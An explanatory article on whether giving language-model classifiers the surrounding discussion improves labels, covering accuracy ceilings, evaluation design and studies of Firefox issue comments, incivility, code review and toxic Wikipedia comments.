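# Context dependence in language-model classification: labelling messages alone and with the surrounding discussion

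## When a label depends on the surrounding discussion

Text classification means sorting pieces of writing into a fixed set of categories. An email provider sorts mail into spam and everything else, and a moderation team sorts comments into those that break the rules and those that don't. A program that does this sorting is called a classifier, and it usually labels each message without using the surrounding conversation. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) still describes this as the usual approach for systems that detect hate speech, toxicity or constructive comments.

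Labelling each message alone takes little computation and works well enough for many messages. It fails on a message like "Yes, let's do that", which might be a reply to a proposed bug fix or a lunch invitation. Readers need the previous message to tell which.

The *target* is the message that needs a label. *Context* is any text outside the target that the labeller, human or machine, may read. An *isolated classifier* receives only the target, while a *context-aware classifier* also receives some context. Researchers score both by comparing their output with a *gold label*, the label that human annotators gave the same message. It matters a good deal whether those annotators read the context. A *context-sensitive item* is a message whose human label changes once the annotators read the context.

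Researchers use such classifiers to study what people ask chatbots for and to find useful comments in long technical discussions, and platforms use them to moderate content. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would move more of its content enforcement to advanced AI systems over the next few years. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) warns that language models struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

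### Building a classifier and scoring it

A researcher can turn a language model into a classifier by prompting or fine-tuning it. Prompting means describing the categories to a ready-made model, perhaps with a few labelled examples. Fine-tuning means training the model further on labelled examples, often thousands, until its weights fit the task.

A smaller model can label better than larger ones. *EgoInstruct* (2025), a dataset of face-to-face lessons filmed from a first-person view, compares a fine-tuned BERT (a small language model from 2018) with prompted GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. BERT did better when each model labelled utterances one by one. The proposed explanation is that BERT learned the project's labelling rules through fine-tuning, whereas the large models sometimes followed common sense instead of those rules.

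Accuracy, the share of messages that get the right label, is misleading when one category is rare. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) had annotators read 8,018 tweets along with the tweets before them, and the annotators judged 800 abusive. A program that always answers "not abusive" would be 90% accurate on this set without finding any of the abuse.

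Hence precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are right, recall is the share of true items that the classifier finds, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two, so a classifier can't get a good F1 by flagging everything. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) used a language model to sort conversations into Asking, Doing and Expressing, and checked the result against 194 conversations that one author had labelled by hand. For Expressing, recall was 0.78 and precision 0.35, which gives an F1 of roughly 0.48. The model found nearly four in five of the true cases, but about two thirds of the conversations it put in that category belonged elsewhere. Many papers report macro F1, the average of the F1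 scores for each category. By that measure, the program that never finds abuse in the tweets scores 0.474.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers, corrected for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If two annotators each flag a random 10% of messages, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Two annotators who each flag 10% of messages and agree on 91% therefore have a kappa of only 0.5.

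### Four ways a message can need its context

Some messages depend on earlier ones for their meaning. In "Yes, do that", the word "that" refers to something in the previous message, and "not on Windows" leaves out most of the sentence. Menini's annotators found tweets of both kinds, along with others that gave too little information to judge with confidence until the annotators saw the preceding tweets.

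An agreement label describes a relation between two messages, so it depends on context even when the comment's meaning is clear. "The earth is warming" can agree with one parent comment and contradict another. Question-and-answer labels also describe relations between messages. In *EgoInstruct*, language models that labelled utterances alone sometimes placed an answer before its question or swapped the speakers' roles, and most of these errors went away when the models received the full conversation.

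Context can also change how the tone of a message is read. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "Great argument!" posted in reply to a comment that calls someone inherently stupid. The words are praise, but the reply is almost certainly not meant that way. Words that seem negative can also be meant kindly. In *Empath* (2026), a study of crisis counselling chats, a model that received each utterance alone tended to label a counsellor's "That sounds really hard" as negative, although it was meant to comfort. With context, the emotion label changed more often for the people seeking help than for the volunteers (63.9% against 56.0%). Without context, it changed slightly more often for the volunteers (86.8% against 84.2%). These figures compare one set of model labels with another, so they show that context changes the output, but not that it improves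 it. The judgement that the labels improved rests on how much more sensible they look with context, which in this case is quite a lot.

Lastly, the evidence may be scattered. Meta gives the example of an account takeover that involves a login from a new location, a changed password and some profile edits, none of which would worry a reviewer on its own. The same happens in conversations when a user splits one thought over several posts, or when a dozen mild remarks add up to harassment. No single message contains enough evidence to justify the label, even when read with its parent comment.

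### Kinds of context

Adding the parent comment requires the least extra input, and it is often enough for a reply that refers to something earlier. A title or description requires little more and gives the model the topic of the whole discussion. *BenCoDiC* (2026), a collection of Bengali comments on political news labelled for cyberbullying, uses both. The input for a top-level comment is the video caption followed by the comment. For a reply, it is the caption, the parent comment and then the reply. In software projects, the equivalent of the caption is the issue description, meaning the title and opening text of a bug report. Saha, Sun and Chaparro (2025), in *Evaluating Language Model Applications for Identifying Solution-Related Content in Issue Report Discussions*, wrote two versions of each prompt, one with the description and one without.

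A message window is a fixed number of neighbouring messages. Menini and colleagues tried one, two and three preceding tweets, and also all of them. Even with the whole recovered thread, deleted tweets can leave gaps, so the message that appears just before the target may not be the one it answers. A window can also include later messages, but a later "thanks, that fixed it" reveals the label of the earlier message. A historian of the project can use that information, but a moderator who must decide now does not have it yet.

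Whole threads can also be too long for a model. The models in *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), which label expressions of grievance in several languages, accept at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). The target goes first and is never cut short, and context fills the remaining space. Summarizing a long thread can also make it fit, but the summary may omit a line that the label depends on.

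All of these come from the conversation. Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, distinguish conversational context from background context, the knowledge about the world that the discussion takes for granted. Recognising a coded slur may depend more on knowing a fact about a politician than on seeing the parent comment. One way to supply background context is retrieval, which finds relevant text elsewhere and adds it to the input. For instance, a system could add the opening sentences of the Wikipedia article on each person the post names. Brook and Markov instead had a language model write a short background note for each post.

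### The ceiling on accuracy

How much can context be worth? There is an exact answer for an ideal classifier.

Let x be the text of the target and y its gold label. Among all messages that read exactly x, a share p(y|x) carries the label y. An isolated classifier has nothing to distinguish these messages from one another, so it can do no better than answer with the commonest label every time, and it is then right with probability max_y p(y|x). Weighting each text by how often it occurs, p(x), gives the best accuracy possible from the target alone:

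$$A_{\text{target}} = \sum_x p(x)\,\max_y p(y \mid x)$$

This limit holds however good the model is. A stronger model can climb towards the ceiling, but only more information will raise it.

Now add the context c. The best possible accuracy becomes

$$A_{\text{context}} = \sum_{x,c} p(x,c)\,\max_y p(y \mid x,c)$$

The second number is never lower than the first. The informal reason is that a classifier with access to the context is free to ignore it and answer exactly as before. The algebra makes the same point. For a given x, p(y|x) is the average of p(y|x,c) over all the contexts in which x turns up, and choosing one label for all those contexts cannot beat choosing the best label in each:

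$$\max_y \sum_c p(c \mid x)\,p(y \mid x,c) \;\le\; \sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\max_y p(y \mid x,c)$$

The two sides are equal when the same label is the best guess in every context. Context can therefore shift the odds without improving accuracy. If "Yes, let's do that" accepts a bug fix 75% of the time in some threads and 55% of the time in the others, the best guess is "accepts a fix" in all of them, so seeing the thread changes how confident the classifier should be but not which label it should choose.

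Nobody can compute these sums for real conversations, because long messages almost never recur word for word. The formulas provide a guarantee about an ideal classifier, and it is easy to rely too heavily on that guarantee.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 messages from a software project, each message is labelled by whether it accepts a bug fix. One hundred of them read "Yes, let's do that", of which 60 accept a fix and 40 accept something else. A classifier that sees each message alone does best by labelling all 100 as accepting a fix, which gets 60 right. A classifier that also sees the thread gets all 100 right. If both are 90% accurate on the other 900 messages, the first scores 87% overall and the second 91%.

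That comparison assumes that the extra text doesn't reduce accuracy on the ordinary messages. Suppose instead that it lowers accuracy on those 900 messages from 90% to 85%.

| | Right among the 100 | Right among the other 900 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 60 | 810 | 87% |
| Context-aware, no distraction | 100 | 810 | 91% |
| Context-aware, some distraction | 100 | 765 | 86.5% |

The distracted classifier has solved every single message that needed context, and it still loses.

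The break-even point is easy to find. Context gains 40 correct labels among the 100, so it pays as long as it costs fewer than 40 among the 900. That is a loss of 40/900, or about 4.4 percentage points. In general, if a share s of messages needs context, and context raises accuracy on them by g, the tolerable loss d on the rest is

$$d = \frac{s\,g}{1-s}$$

With s = 0.1 and g = 0.4 this gives the same 4.4 points. This is a best case, because it assumes that the classifier reads the thread perfectly. If it labels only 80 of the 100 context-sensitive messages correctly, the tolerable loss halves to 2.2 points. If only 20 messages in 1,000 are of the "Yes, let's do that" kind, the tolerable loss is 0.8 points even with perfect reading. So when context-sensitive messages are rare, the whole benefit disappears if distraction lowers accuracy on the other messages even very slightly, and a study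 that reports only the total will find that context "doesn't help". Scoring the context-sensitive messages separately would show the gain on those messages and the loss on the rest.

### Why a real model can do worse with more text

An ideal classifier would use the true p(y|x,c), so it would ignore the context whenever the context didn't affect the label. A fine-tuned model has to learn when to do this from a limited number of examples, and longer inputs contain more accidental patterns that it can learn by mistake. *ConvAbuse* (2021), a study of abuse in conversations with chatbots, trained classifiers on the user's message alone, then with one earlier turn, then with three. The two simpler types of classifier got worse as the context grew, possibly because the data became too sparse for the longer inputs.

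Adding context can also help up to a point, after which adding more reduces the gain. *Context-aware child-directed speech detection from long-form recordings* (2026) reports on a classifier that decides from audio whether a speaker is addressing a child. Its F1 was 53.2% on the utterance alone, 67.0% with 10 seconds of context and 63.7% with 30 seconds. The researchers suspect that longer stretches dilute the useful signal, but they say they can't prove it. Text may also behave differently from audio.

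Dilution is a particular worry when the message being labelled is short. In Brook and Markov's experiment, the background notes averaged 78 tokens and the posts only 17, so when the two were joined, most of the input was the note. On a set of implicitly hateful tweets, their classifier reached a macro F1 of 0.72 with no context and 0.73 with the note appended to the post. The same notes helped more when they were encoded separately from the posts and the results were then combined, which raised the score to 0.75. Appending Wikipedia extracts instead lowered it to 0.70. These differences are small.

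Prompted models avoid the sparsity problem because they don't train on the data. They can still confuse the target message with its neighbours, for example by giving a polite reply the label that belongs to its hostile parent.

### Which comparisons are fair

A researcher testing whether context helps must decide whether the annotators see the surrounding discussion and whether the model does. These two choices give four possible experiments.

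| | Model receives the target only | Model receives target and context |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotators read the target only** | Can the model reproduce a judgement of the bare message? | Can it do so despite extra text that the annotators never read? |
| **Annotators read target and context** | How much of an informed judgement can the model recover from the message alone? | Can the model reproduce an informed judgement when it has the same information? |

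Comparisons along a row are fair in the basic sense that the gold labels stay the same and only the model's input changes. *BenCoDiC* uses the same messages, labels, and training and test split in both conditions. *EgoInstruct* departs from this slightly because its prompted models labelled utterances one at a time without context, but labelled the whole conversation in a single prompt with context. Some of the improvement may therefore come from batch labelling.

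The two rows test different things, however. If the annotators read only the target, their labels cannot depend on anything in the thread. In the notation above, p(y|x,c) equals p(y|x), so the two ceilings coincide and even an ideal classifier gains nothing from context. A real classifier can only do equally well or worse with context, and if it correctly identifies "Great argument!" as a sneer, that counts as an error against the gold label. Only the row in which annotators also read the context tests whether context helps. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that people change some of their labels when they read the parent comment. For that reason, they scored every classifier against labels that annotators had made in context, whether or not the classifier itself used context.

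Comparing down a column keeps the model's input fixed and changes the gold labels. This can show which kind of judgement is harder to reproduce, but not whether an isolated classifier is better than a context-aware one. The direct way to measure how much the labels themselves change is to have one panel rate a set of items from the target alone and another rate the same items with full context, as in *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics*.

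The comparison to avoid is the diagonal one, from top left to bottom right, because it changes both the labels and the input. Menini and colleagues made this comparison with a BERT classifier. It scored a macro F1 of 0.893 on single tweets labelled by annotators who had also read only single tweets, and 0.766 when both the classifier and the annotators had the preceding tweet or tweets. The second set had fewer abusive examples, but the gap remained when they cut both sets to the same size and balance (0.903 against 0.772 with one preceding tweet in the model's input). The extra text may have confused the model, or judgements made in context may be harder to predict, with or without the extra text. Brook and Markov cite the result as a demonstration that naively adding a lot of context can do more harm than good. It may show that, but settling the question would require the score of BERT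 without the preceding tweets against the in-context labels, which Menini and colleagues don't report.

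## Finding solutions in Firefox issue reports

Software projects usually discuss each bug or planned change in an issue report, which opens with a description of the problem, followed by comments from developers. Some of these discussions get long. In one Firefox report, about the part of the address bar that identifies a website, 13 people wrote 37 comments. After several failed attempts at a fix, the report lay idle for almost a year. The developer who took it over had to read all the comments to find out what others had tried.

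Saha and colleagues tested whether a classifier could identify the comments that such a developer needs. They count a comment as solution-related if it proposes a solution, assesses a proposed one, or describes the code changes that implement it. Comments about reproducing the bug or reviewing someone's code don't count. A code review can look a lot like a proposed solution. For example, "We already null-check for gURLBar, so remove this if condition" is a review of code that somebody else wrote.

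### Classifying each comment alone

The data come from 356 resolved Firefox issues filed between 2010 and 2023, with 4,917 comments in total. Fifty of the comments were used to develop the prompts, which left 788 solution-related comments and 4,079 others for the tests.

The gold labels come from an earlier project in which seven researchers annotated whole issue reports, with at least two people on each report. The annotators could therefore read the discussion around a comment, whereas the classifiers in the main experiment received only the comment itself. Saha and colleagues deliberately chose this design to see how well a model could do with only the text of a comment. They used whole comments rather than single sentences because a solution often runs over several sentences. *Automatic Assistance to Reduce Information Overload during Software Issue Report Understanding* (2026) instead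 uses the single sentence as its unit.

Prompting gave the weakest results. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3, an open-weight model from Meta, reached an F1 of 0.517 at best. For comparison, flagging every comment would score 0.28.

Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, did better. A support vector machine, a simple and standard classifier that looks for the boundary that best separates two groups, reached 0.663 when trained on embeddings from OpenAI.

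The fine-tuned models scored highest. RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, scored 0.692, and the fine-tuned Llama-3 scored 0.716 despite having only 8 billion parameters. Llama-3 found 660 of the 788 solutions (a recall of 0.838) and raised about 394 false alarms (a precision of 0.626).

A majority vote among the support vector machine, RoBERTa and fine-tuned Llama-3 raised F1 to 0.737. This gain is small and probably slightly overstated, because the combination was the best of 47 that the researchers scored on the same comments.

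A smaller experiment suggests that an F1 of about 0.7 is not the ceiling for classifying comments without their context. Saha and colleagues also tested their models on ten issues each from Chromium, the browser project behind Chrome, and GnuCash, a personal finance program. RoBERTa trained only on Firefox scored 0.507 on GnuCash. When the training data also included the other nine GnuCash issues, it scored 0.961, still without any context. On Chromium, the same change raised its score from 0.684 to 0.895. These tests contain only 38 and 20 solution-related comments, and a jump that large from roughly 130 extra training comments is odd enough that somebody should repeat the experiment. Llama-3 scored much lower with the same training data (0.589 and 0.500). But if the RoBERTa result holds up, a classifier can label comments from some projects very well without context.

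### Where the three best models failed

The support vector machine, RoBERTa and fine-tuned Llama-3 all misclassified the same 183 comments. Of these, 108 were false positives and 75 were missed solutions. Two researchers read a random sample of 50, consulting the rest of the discussion when necessary, and noted the likely cause of each error.

| Likely cause | False positives | Missed solutions |
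|---|---|---|
| Missing context | 8 | 12 |
| Comment about a solution already in place | 9 | 0 |
| Misleading keywords | 6 | 0 |
| Little text written by a developer | 0 | 3 |
| Solution phrased as a question | 0 | 2 |
| Hard even for people | 3 | 0 |
| No clear pattern | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 32 | 18 |

Missing context explains two thirds of the missed solutions. These comments were mostly short or abstract. One comment in the labelled data contains the words "I guess that's not really feasible", and the annotators treated it as an assessment of a solution. It is one, provided that "that" refers to a proposed solution, which a reader can only learn from an earlier comment. (This comment may not be among the twelve, but it shows the difficulty.)

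A typical context error among the false positives is labelling a comment as a solution when it describes a good fix for a different bug. A reader couldn't see the mismatch from the comment alone, but would see it from the issue's title.

The other causes seem less related to context. All three models labelled one developer's comment, "We could avoid spreading the use of the horribly-named 'pageproxystate' attribute", as a solution, but it was feedback on an existing one. The phrase "created attachment" also led to errors, because developers attach screenshots and log files that illustrate a bug as well as patches that fix it.

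These causes can overlap. Seeing the existing patch would help to show that the remark about the attribute concerns it, so some of the nine errors in that row might also be context errors. The two researchers agreed on 89% of cases (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89), so they were applying the categories consistently. But their agreement doesn't show that the diagnoses were correct, and nobody tested them by giving the three models the missing text to see whether the errors went away.

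Errors attributed to missing context may not always be caused by it. Fine-tuned Llama-3 made another 193 errors on comments that both of the other models labelled correctly. The researchers read 51 of these and attributed 8 of the 43 false positives among them to missing context. But RoBERTa and the support vector machine had labelled those 8 comments correctly without seeing any context either.

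Part of the answer may be that Llama-3 flags more comments than RoBERTa, about 1,050 against 830. A model that tends to label unclear comments "not a solution" will be right about most of them, since five in six comments aren't solutions. So a person may well need the thread to be sure of a label that such a model gets right without it.

Technical language was a more common cause of the errors that only Llama-3 made, accounting for 26 of the 43 false positives. In one, a developer explained why a website was misidentifying the browser. The comment contained a code snippet and the word "implement", and Llama-3 labelled this explanation of the problem as a solution.

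### How much context could repair

Saha and colleagues don't quantify the effect of the missing context, but it can be roughly estimated from their results. Missing context explained a quarter of the sampled false positives, which would be 27 of all 108 shared false positives, and two thirds of the 75 shared misses, which is 50. If context corrected all 77 errors and caused no new ones, fine-tuned Llama-3 would have 710 true positives instead of 660, 367 false positives instead of about 394, and 78 misses instead of 128. Its precision would rise to 0.66 and its recall to 0.90, lifting F1 from 0.716 to about 0.76. This gain is modest, but about twice the gain from the majority vote.

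The estimate is imprecise because the sample is small. With 8 cases out of 32, a 95% confidence interval for the share of false positives runs from about 13% to 42%. With 12 out of 18, the interval for the misses runs from 44% to 84%. F1 is about 0.745 using the low ends of both intervals and about 0.777 using the high ends.

The estimate also leaves out most of Llama-3's roughly 520 errors. If the 8 context errors among the 43 false positives that only Llama-3 made are representative, they represent another 32 correctable false positives, which would raise the central estimate to about 0.775. The analysis did not cover a further 146 errors that Llama-3 shared with only one other model.

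The weakest assumption is that context would cause no new errors. The 77 repairable comments are only 1.6% of the test set, so a low rate of new errors would reach the break-even point from the worked example. From the repaired F1 of 0.76, about 117 new false alarms, or under 3% of the comments that aren't solutions, would return F1 to its original value.

### Adding the issue description to the prompt

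The prompting experiment gives some idea of how easily that could happen. Saha and colleagues ran five prompts on Llama-3, with and without the issue description. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, a few-shot prompt adds labelled examples, and a chain-of-thought prompt adds examples with the reasoning written out.

| Prompt | Precision without → with description | Recall without → with | F1 without → with |
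|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.406 → 0.356 | 0.700 → 0.753 | 0.514 → 0.483 |
| Few-shot, 4 examples | 0.377 → 0.341 | 0.742 → 0.779 | 0.500 → 0.474 |
| Few-shot, 7 examples | 0.394 → 0.344 | 0.729 → 0.774 | 0.511 → 0.476 |
| Chain-of-thought, 4 examples | 0.390 → 0.324 | 0.727 → 0.800 | 0.507 → 0.462 |
| Chain-of-thought, 7 examples | 0.414 → 0.378 | 0.686 → 0.632 | 0.517 → 0.473 |

F1 fell in all five pairs. On average, precision dropped by 12.01% and F1 by 7.11%, while recall rose by 4.29%. These are relative changes; the average F1 fell from about 0.51 to 0.47. The researchers ran every prompt three times, and the standard deviation of F1 between runs was only 0.0049, so chance variation in the model's answers can't explain the drop.

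Converted from percentages to numbers of comments, the zero-shot results show that adding the description let Llama-3 find about 42 more solutions but produced about 266 more false alarms. That is more than twice the number of false alarms that would cancel the improvement estimated above. A fine-tuned model might behave quite differently.

Saha and colleagues suggest that the description overloaded the model, which already had to handle the task, the comment, the output format and sometimes several examples. The prompts asked for a 0 or a 1, and Llama-3 gave some other answer 2,674 times out of 146,010. The paper's best evidence is that all but 12 of these answers came from prompts that included the description. Falling quality with longer prompts is also a familiar problem when models code team conversations.

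But overload fits only part of the data. Under 4% of the answers to prompts with a description are malformed, and an answer that is neither 0 nor 1 can add a false alarm only if the scoring treats it as a yes. Length alone doesn't seem to be the cause either, since without the description, the longer prompts with seven examples did slightly better than those with four.

If the description simply overloaded the model, the model should miss more solutions as well as raise more false alarms. That happened with only one of the five prompts, the chain-of-thought prompt with seven examples. With the other four, Llama-3 answered "solution" more often and found more of the actual solutions. One possible reason is that the description makes every comment on the same topic look relevant, and the model then mislabels relevant comments as solutions. The experiment doesn't show whether this or overload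 is the right explanation, but the remedies differ. Shorter context would ease overload, whereas a clearer instruction about what counts as a solution, or a stricter threshold, would do more to stop the model from labelling too many comments as solutions.

The description is also only one kind of context, and probably not the most useful one for many of the missed solutions. It could show that a comment fixes the wrong bug, but to tell what "that" refers to in the twentieth comment, a model usually needs the neighbouring comments, which Saha and colleagues didn't try including.

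They also did not fine-tune a model on comments together with their context. Training time was an obstacle, because fine-tuning Llama-3 in a single configuration took about three days on their machines. Llama-3 dates from 2024, and much stronger models are now available. A model that follows instructions better might at least produce fewer malformed answers.

For future work, the researchers propose extracting only the most useful parts of the description, such as the error message or the steps that reproduce the bug. A summary of the discussion is another option. To help predict toxicity, *Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub* (2025) uses prompts to summarise how conversations develop on GitHub, where many projects host their code and discuss issues.

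The error analysis and the prompting test conflict less than they first appear to, because the error analysis concerns trained models that often lacked the surrounding discussion, and the prompting test gave a different model a different piece of text.

### Adding the previous message

In *Incivility Detection in Open Source Code Review and Issue Discussions*, Ferreira, Rafiq and Cheng (2022) gave a fine-tuned model the previous message as context, and the model performed worse.

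The researchers were looking for incivility, which they define as an unnecessarily disrespectful tone. Their two datasets contain 1,533 emails about rejected changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and 5,511 comments from GitHub issues that project maintainers had locked as "too heated". A BERT model first separated messages with an emotional tone from purely technical ones, then labelled sentences from the emotional messages as civil or uncivil. To test context, the researchers joined each text being classified to the email or comment before it and trained BERT again.

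Precision and recall fell most in the first step. On the Linux emails, precision for messages with a tone fell from 0.88 to 0.67, and recall from 0.92 to 0.71. On the GitHub comments, precision fell from 0.92 to 0.78, and recall from 0.83 to 0.79. The losses were smaller in the second step. For example, recall for civil sentences in the emails fell from 0.92 to 0.88, and precision did not change.

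The researchers found this counterintuitive, since labelling the messages by hand had led them to expect a benefit. They attribute the result to the conversations not being linear, so the message just before the target may not be the relevant one. They also cite earlier work by Murgia and colleagues, in which previous comments didn't help human raters agree on the emotions in issue comments.

The experiment's design put BERT with context at a disadvantage in some ways. Ferreira and colleagues tuned the training settings for BERT without context, then reused them for BERT with context. They also deleted quoted text from replies before training. Developers on mailing lists often quote the exact lines they are answering, so this step removed the most relevant context, and the whole previous email is a poor substitute.

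A more serious problem is that BERT can label the target message with the tone of the previous one. Ferreira and colleagues recognised this risk and counted how often the tone changes from one message to the next. It changed in up to 7.76% of the emails and 8.05% of the issue comments, which they concluded was too rare to affect the results much.

That conclusion looks wrong, because emails with a tone are also rare. There are only 168 of them, and 7.76% of all 1,533 emails is about 119. The fall in precision and recall on the emails amounts to roughly 73 additional errors, so messages that follow a neighbour with a different tone could account for all of them.

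Results for individual tones are more mixed. On the Linux data, BERT without context misclassified 28.57% of friendly jokes, 22.22% of commanding sentences and around 15% of threats. With the previous email, it classified all of these correctly but did worse on apologies, impatience, mocking and vulgarity.

This pattern is what one would expect if context helps with ambiguous sentences and makes plain ones harder to classify, but it may rest on very few sentences. A rate of 28.57%, for example, could come from two errors in seven sentences. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that classifiers should use the previous message for the difficult tones and leave it out for the straightforward ones. That advice is hard to follow, because one would have to know that a sentence is a joke before deciding whether to look at its context. A system could instead use the context whenever a classifier that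 sees only the sentence is unsure, but this would require reliable confidence scores.

### Showing the model the code under review

Context did help in a more recent experiment on code review. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prompted five models to sort 1,828 comments from OpenStack Nova, an open-source cloud computing project, into 17 categories such as naming, validation and documentation. The models received either the comment alone or the comment with the old and new versions of the code. Industry experts assigned the gold labels after reading both the code and the discussion, so the test meets the condition that annotators should have seen the context.

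Each model answered in two ways, by choosing directly among the 17 categories or by first choosing a broad group. That makes ten comparisons, and the code raised F1 in seven of them. F1 rose by 1.2 to 5.2 percentage points in all six comparisons with models of 70 billion parameters or more, but it rose in only one of the four with 7- or 8-billion-parameter models. However, when the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, chose directly among the categories, its F1 rose from 0.450 to 0.462 while its accuracy fell from 47.7% to 46.3%.

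The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the same size and generation of model that did worse with the Firefox issue descriptions, improved when given the code. Its F1 rose from 0.335 to 0.387 when it chose directly, and from 0.368 to 0.401 when it chose a group first. So a Llama 3 of this size can benefit from extra text in a prompt.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference between large and small models partly to the larger models' ability to handle long inputs, but that can't explain why models of the same size gained in one experiment and lost in the other. The relevance of the added text is a more likely explanation. A review comment is about the code that comes with it, whereas a comment late in a bug discussion may be only distantly related to the opening description. The tasks also differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

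A model can also mislabel text when it has all the relevant context. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) tested Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, on labelling 898 GitHub conversations as toxic or not. Each label applied to a whole conversation, so the model had the full thread. It labelled all 696 non-toxic conversations correctly but found only 101 of the 202 toxic ones.

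Rahman and colleagues also had a smaller model label the conversations and score each one on eight features. They then trained a second classifier to predict where the smaller model's labels were wrong. The most informative feature was escalation, meaning that a conversation grows more tense over time without open insults. A model can miss this pattern even when it is given every comment.

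## Toxic comments judged with and without the comment they answer

Much of the research on context in moderation builds on a short 2020 paper by Pavlopoulos and colleagues. They noticed that public datasets of toxic comments almost never included the preceding comments, and that nobody had published even basic figures on how often context changes a judgement of toxicity. They defined "toxic" as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. Their comments came from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors argue about changes to articles.

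### Two panels for 250 comments

The researchers gave the same 250 randomly chosen comments to two groups of paid online workers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the parent comment and the title of the discussion. Nobody was in both groups, so no rater could remember the context from an earlier round. Three people in each group judged each comment, and the rounded average of their scores became its label.

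In pilot tests, raters who received more of the thread tended to ignore all of it, so the researchers showed only the parent comment and the thread title. They also asked whether the parent was less, more or equally toxic than the reply. This question makes raters read the parent, but it may also prime them to look for toxicity.

The raters without context called 11 comments toxic, and the raters with context called 16 toxic. The label changed for 13 comments (5.2%), of which nine became toxic and four stopped being toxic. One of the nine reads "Pigs Are People Too", followed by a pun. It looks odd but harmless without the parent comment, which asked "But what if the user is a lesbian?" One of the four replied to an editor who worried that people might misread the flame on a gay pride emblem. The reply was "interpreted in what manner? Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?" Raters who didn't see the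 parent called this toxic, but in context it is a clumsy request for clarification.

Most talk-page comments are harmless with or without context, which keeps the share of changed labels down to 5.2%. But the two groups disagreed about 13 of the 20 comments that at least one of them called toxic, and Cohen's kappa between the two sets of labels is only 0.49.

It's less clear that context caused the disagreement. With 13 changes in 250 comments, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.1% to 8.7%. The bigger problem is that there was no second panel without context, so nobody knows how often two panels would disagree after reading the same text. Suppose any panel had an even chance of calling each of 26 comments toxic, and everyone agreed the rest were fine. Two panels would then call about 13 comments toxic each, agree on six or seven of these, and disagree about 13 comments in total.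 The real panels called 11 and 16 comments toxic, agreed on seven and disagreed about 13, which is very close to what chance alone would produce in this example.

The direction of the change is also uncertain. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report a statistically significant rise in toxicity, presumably from a test on the scores before rounding. But in the final labels, a split at least as uneven as nine to four would occur about 27% of the time if context were equally likely to change a label in either direction.

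The larger labelling round gives better evidence that context raises the share of comments judged toxic. Workers called 59 of 10,000 comments (0.6%) toxic when they saw them alone, and 151 of 10,000 different comments (1.5%) toxic when they saw them with context. The gap is too large to be chance, although a difference between the two pools of workers might explain it. In the small experiment, workers without context had called 4.4% of comments toxic, seven times the share in the large one, even though the researchers picked both sets at random with the same limits on length and position in the thread. The main difference between the two experiments seems to be who rated the comments. The small one used 19 workers with context and 23 without, and the large one used 196 with context and 286 without.

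### Adding the parent to a classifier

The researchers used the 20,000 labelled comments to test several classifiers. The simplest was a BiLSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a text word by word in both directions. To make it context-aware, they added a second BiLSTM that read the parent, then joined the two lists of numbers before the final decision. They tried two designs for BERT. In one, a BiLSTM read the parent while BERT read the target, because two copies of BERT didn't fit in their graphics card's memory. In the other, a single BERT read both comments with a separator between them.

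They also tested two classifiers trained on far more data, but without context. One was a BERT model fine-tuned on 100,000 items from Civil Comments, an archive of comments on news sites, and the other was Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity scorer. At test time, they put the parent comment before the target without retraining either classifier.

They report ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 50%. The classifiers in the first three rows below also trained on labels made in context.

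| Classifier and how it received the parent | Target only | With parent |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, second BiLSTM for the parent | 56.4 | 58.0 |
| BERT, BiLSTM for the parent | 73.5 | 74.5 |
| BERT, both comments in one input | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| BERT trained on Civil Comments, texts joined at test time | 78.1 | 81.7 |
| Perspective, texts joined at test time | 79.3 | 81.9 |

The standard errors range from 1.5 to 3.4 points, and none of the gains was statistically significant. When the first three classifiers were trained on labels made without context, adding the parent comment lowered their scores slightly.

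Pavlopoulos and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the rarity of context-sensitive comments. This explanation is incomplete, because toxic comments are rare as well. In the small experiment, nine of the 16 comments judged toxic in context had been judged non-toxic without it. If a similar share held in the larger set, a classifier that saw each comment alone would miss a lot of toxicity that it could detect with the parent comment.

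A shortage of examples is a more convincing reason. Each training set contained 6,000 comments, of which about 90 were toxic in context. Even if half of those needed the parent, BERT had only about 45 examples to learn how a parent changes the meaning of a reply. Each test set had about 30 toxic comments, too few to detect a modest improvement reliably. The two classifiers with the most training data gained 2.6 and 3.6 points from the crudest method. Those gains may be real, but the classifiers could have made them without understanding the exchange, because a toxic parent raises the score of the joined text and toxic comments may tend to draw toxic replies.

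So the experiment found no evidence of a benefit, but it could easily have missed one. The classifiers also did not receive the discussion title, which the raters had seen, and neither raters nor classifiers had anything from further up the thread.

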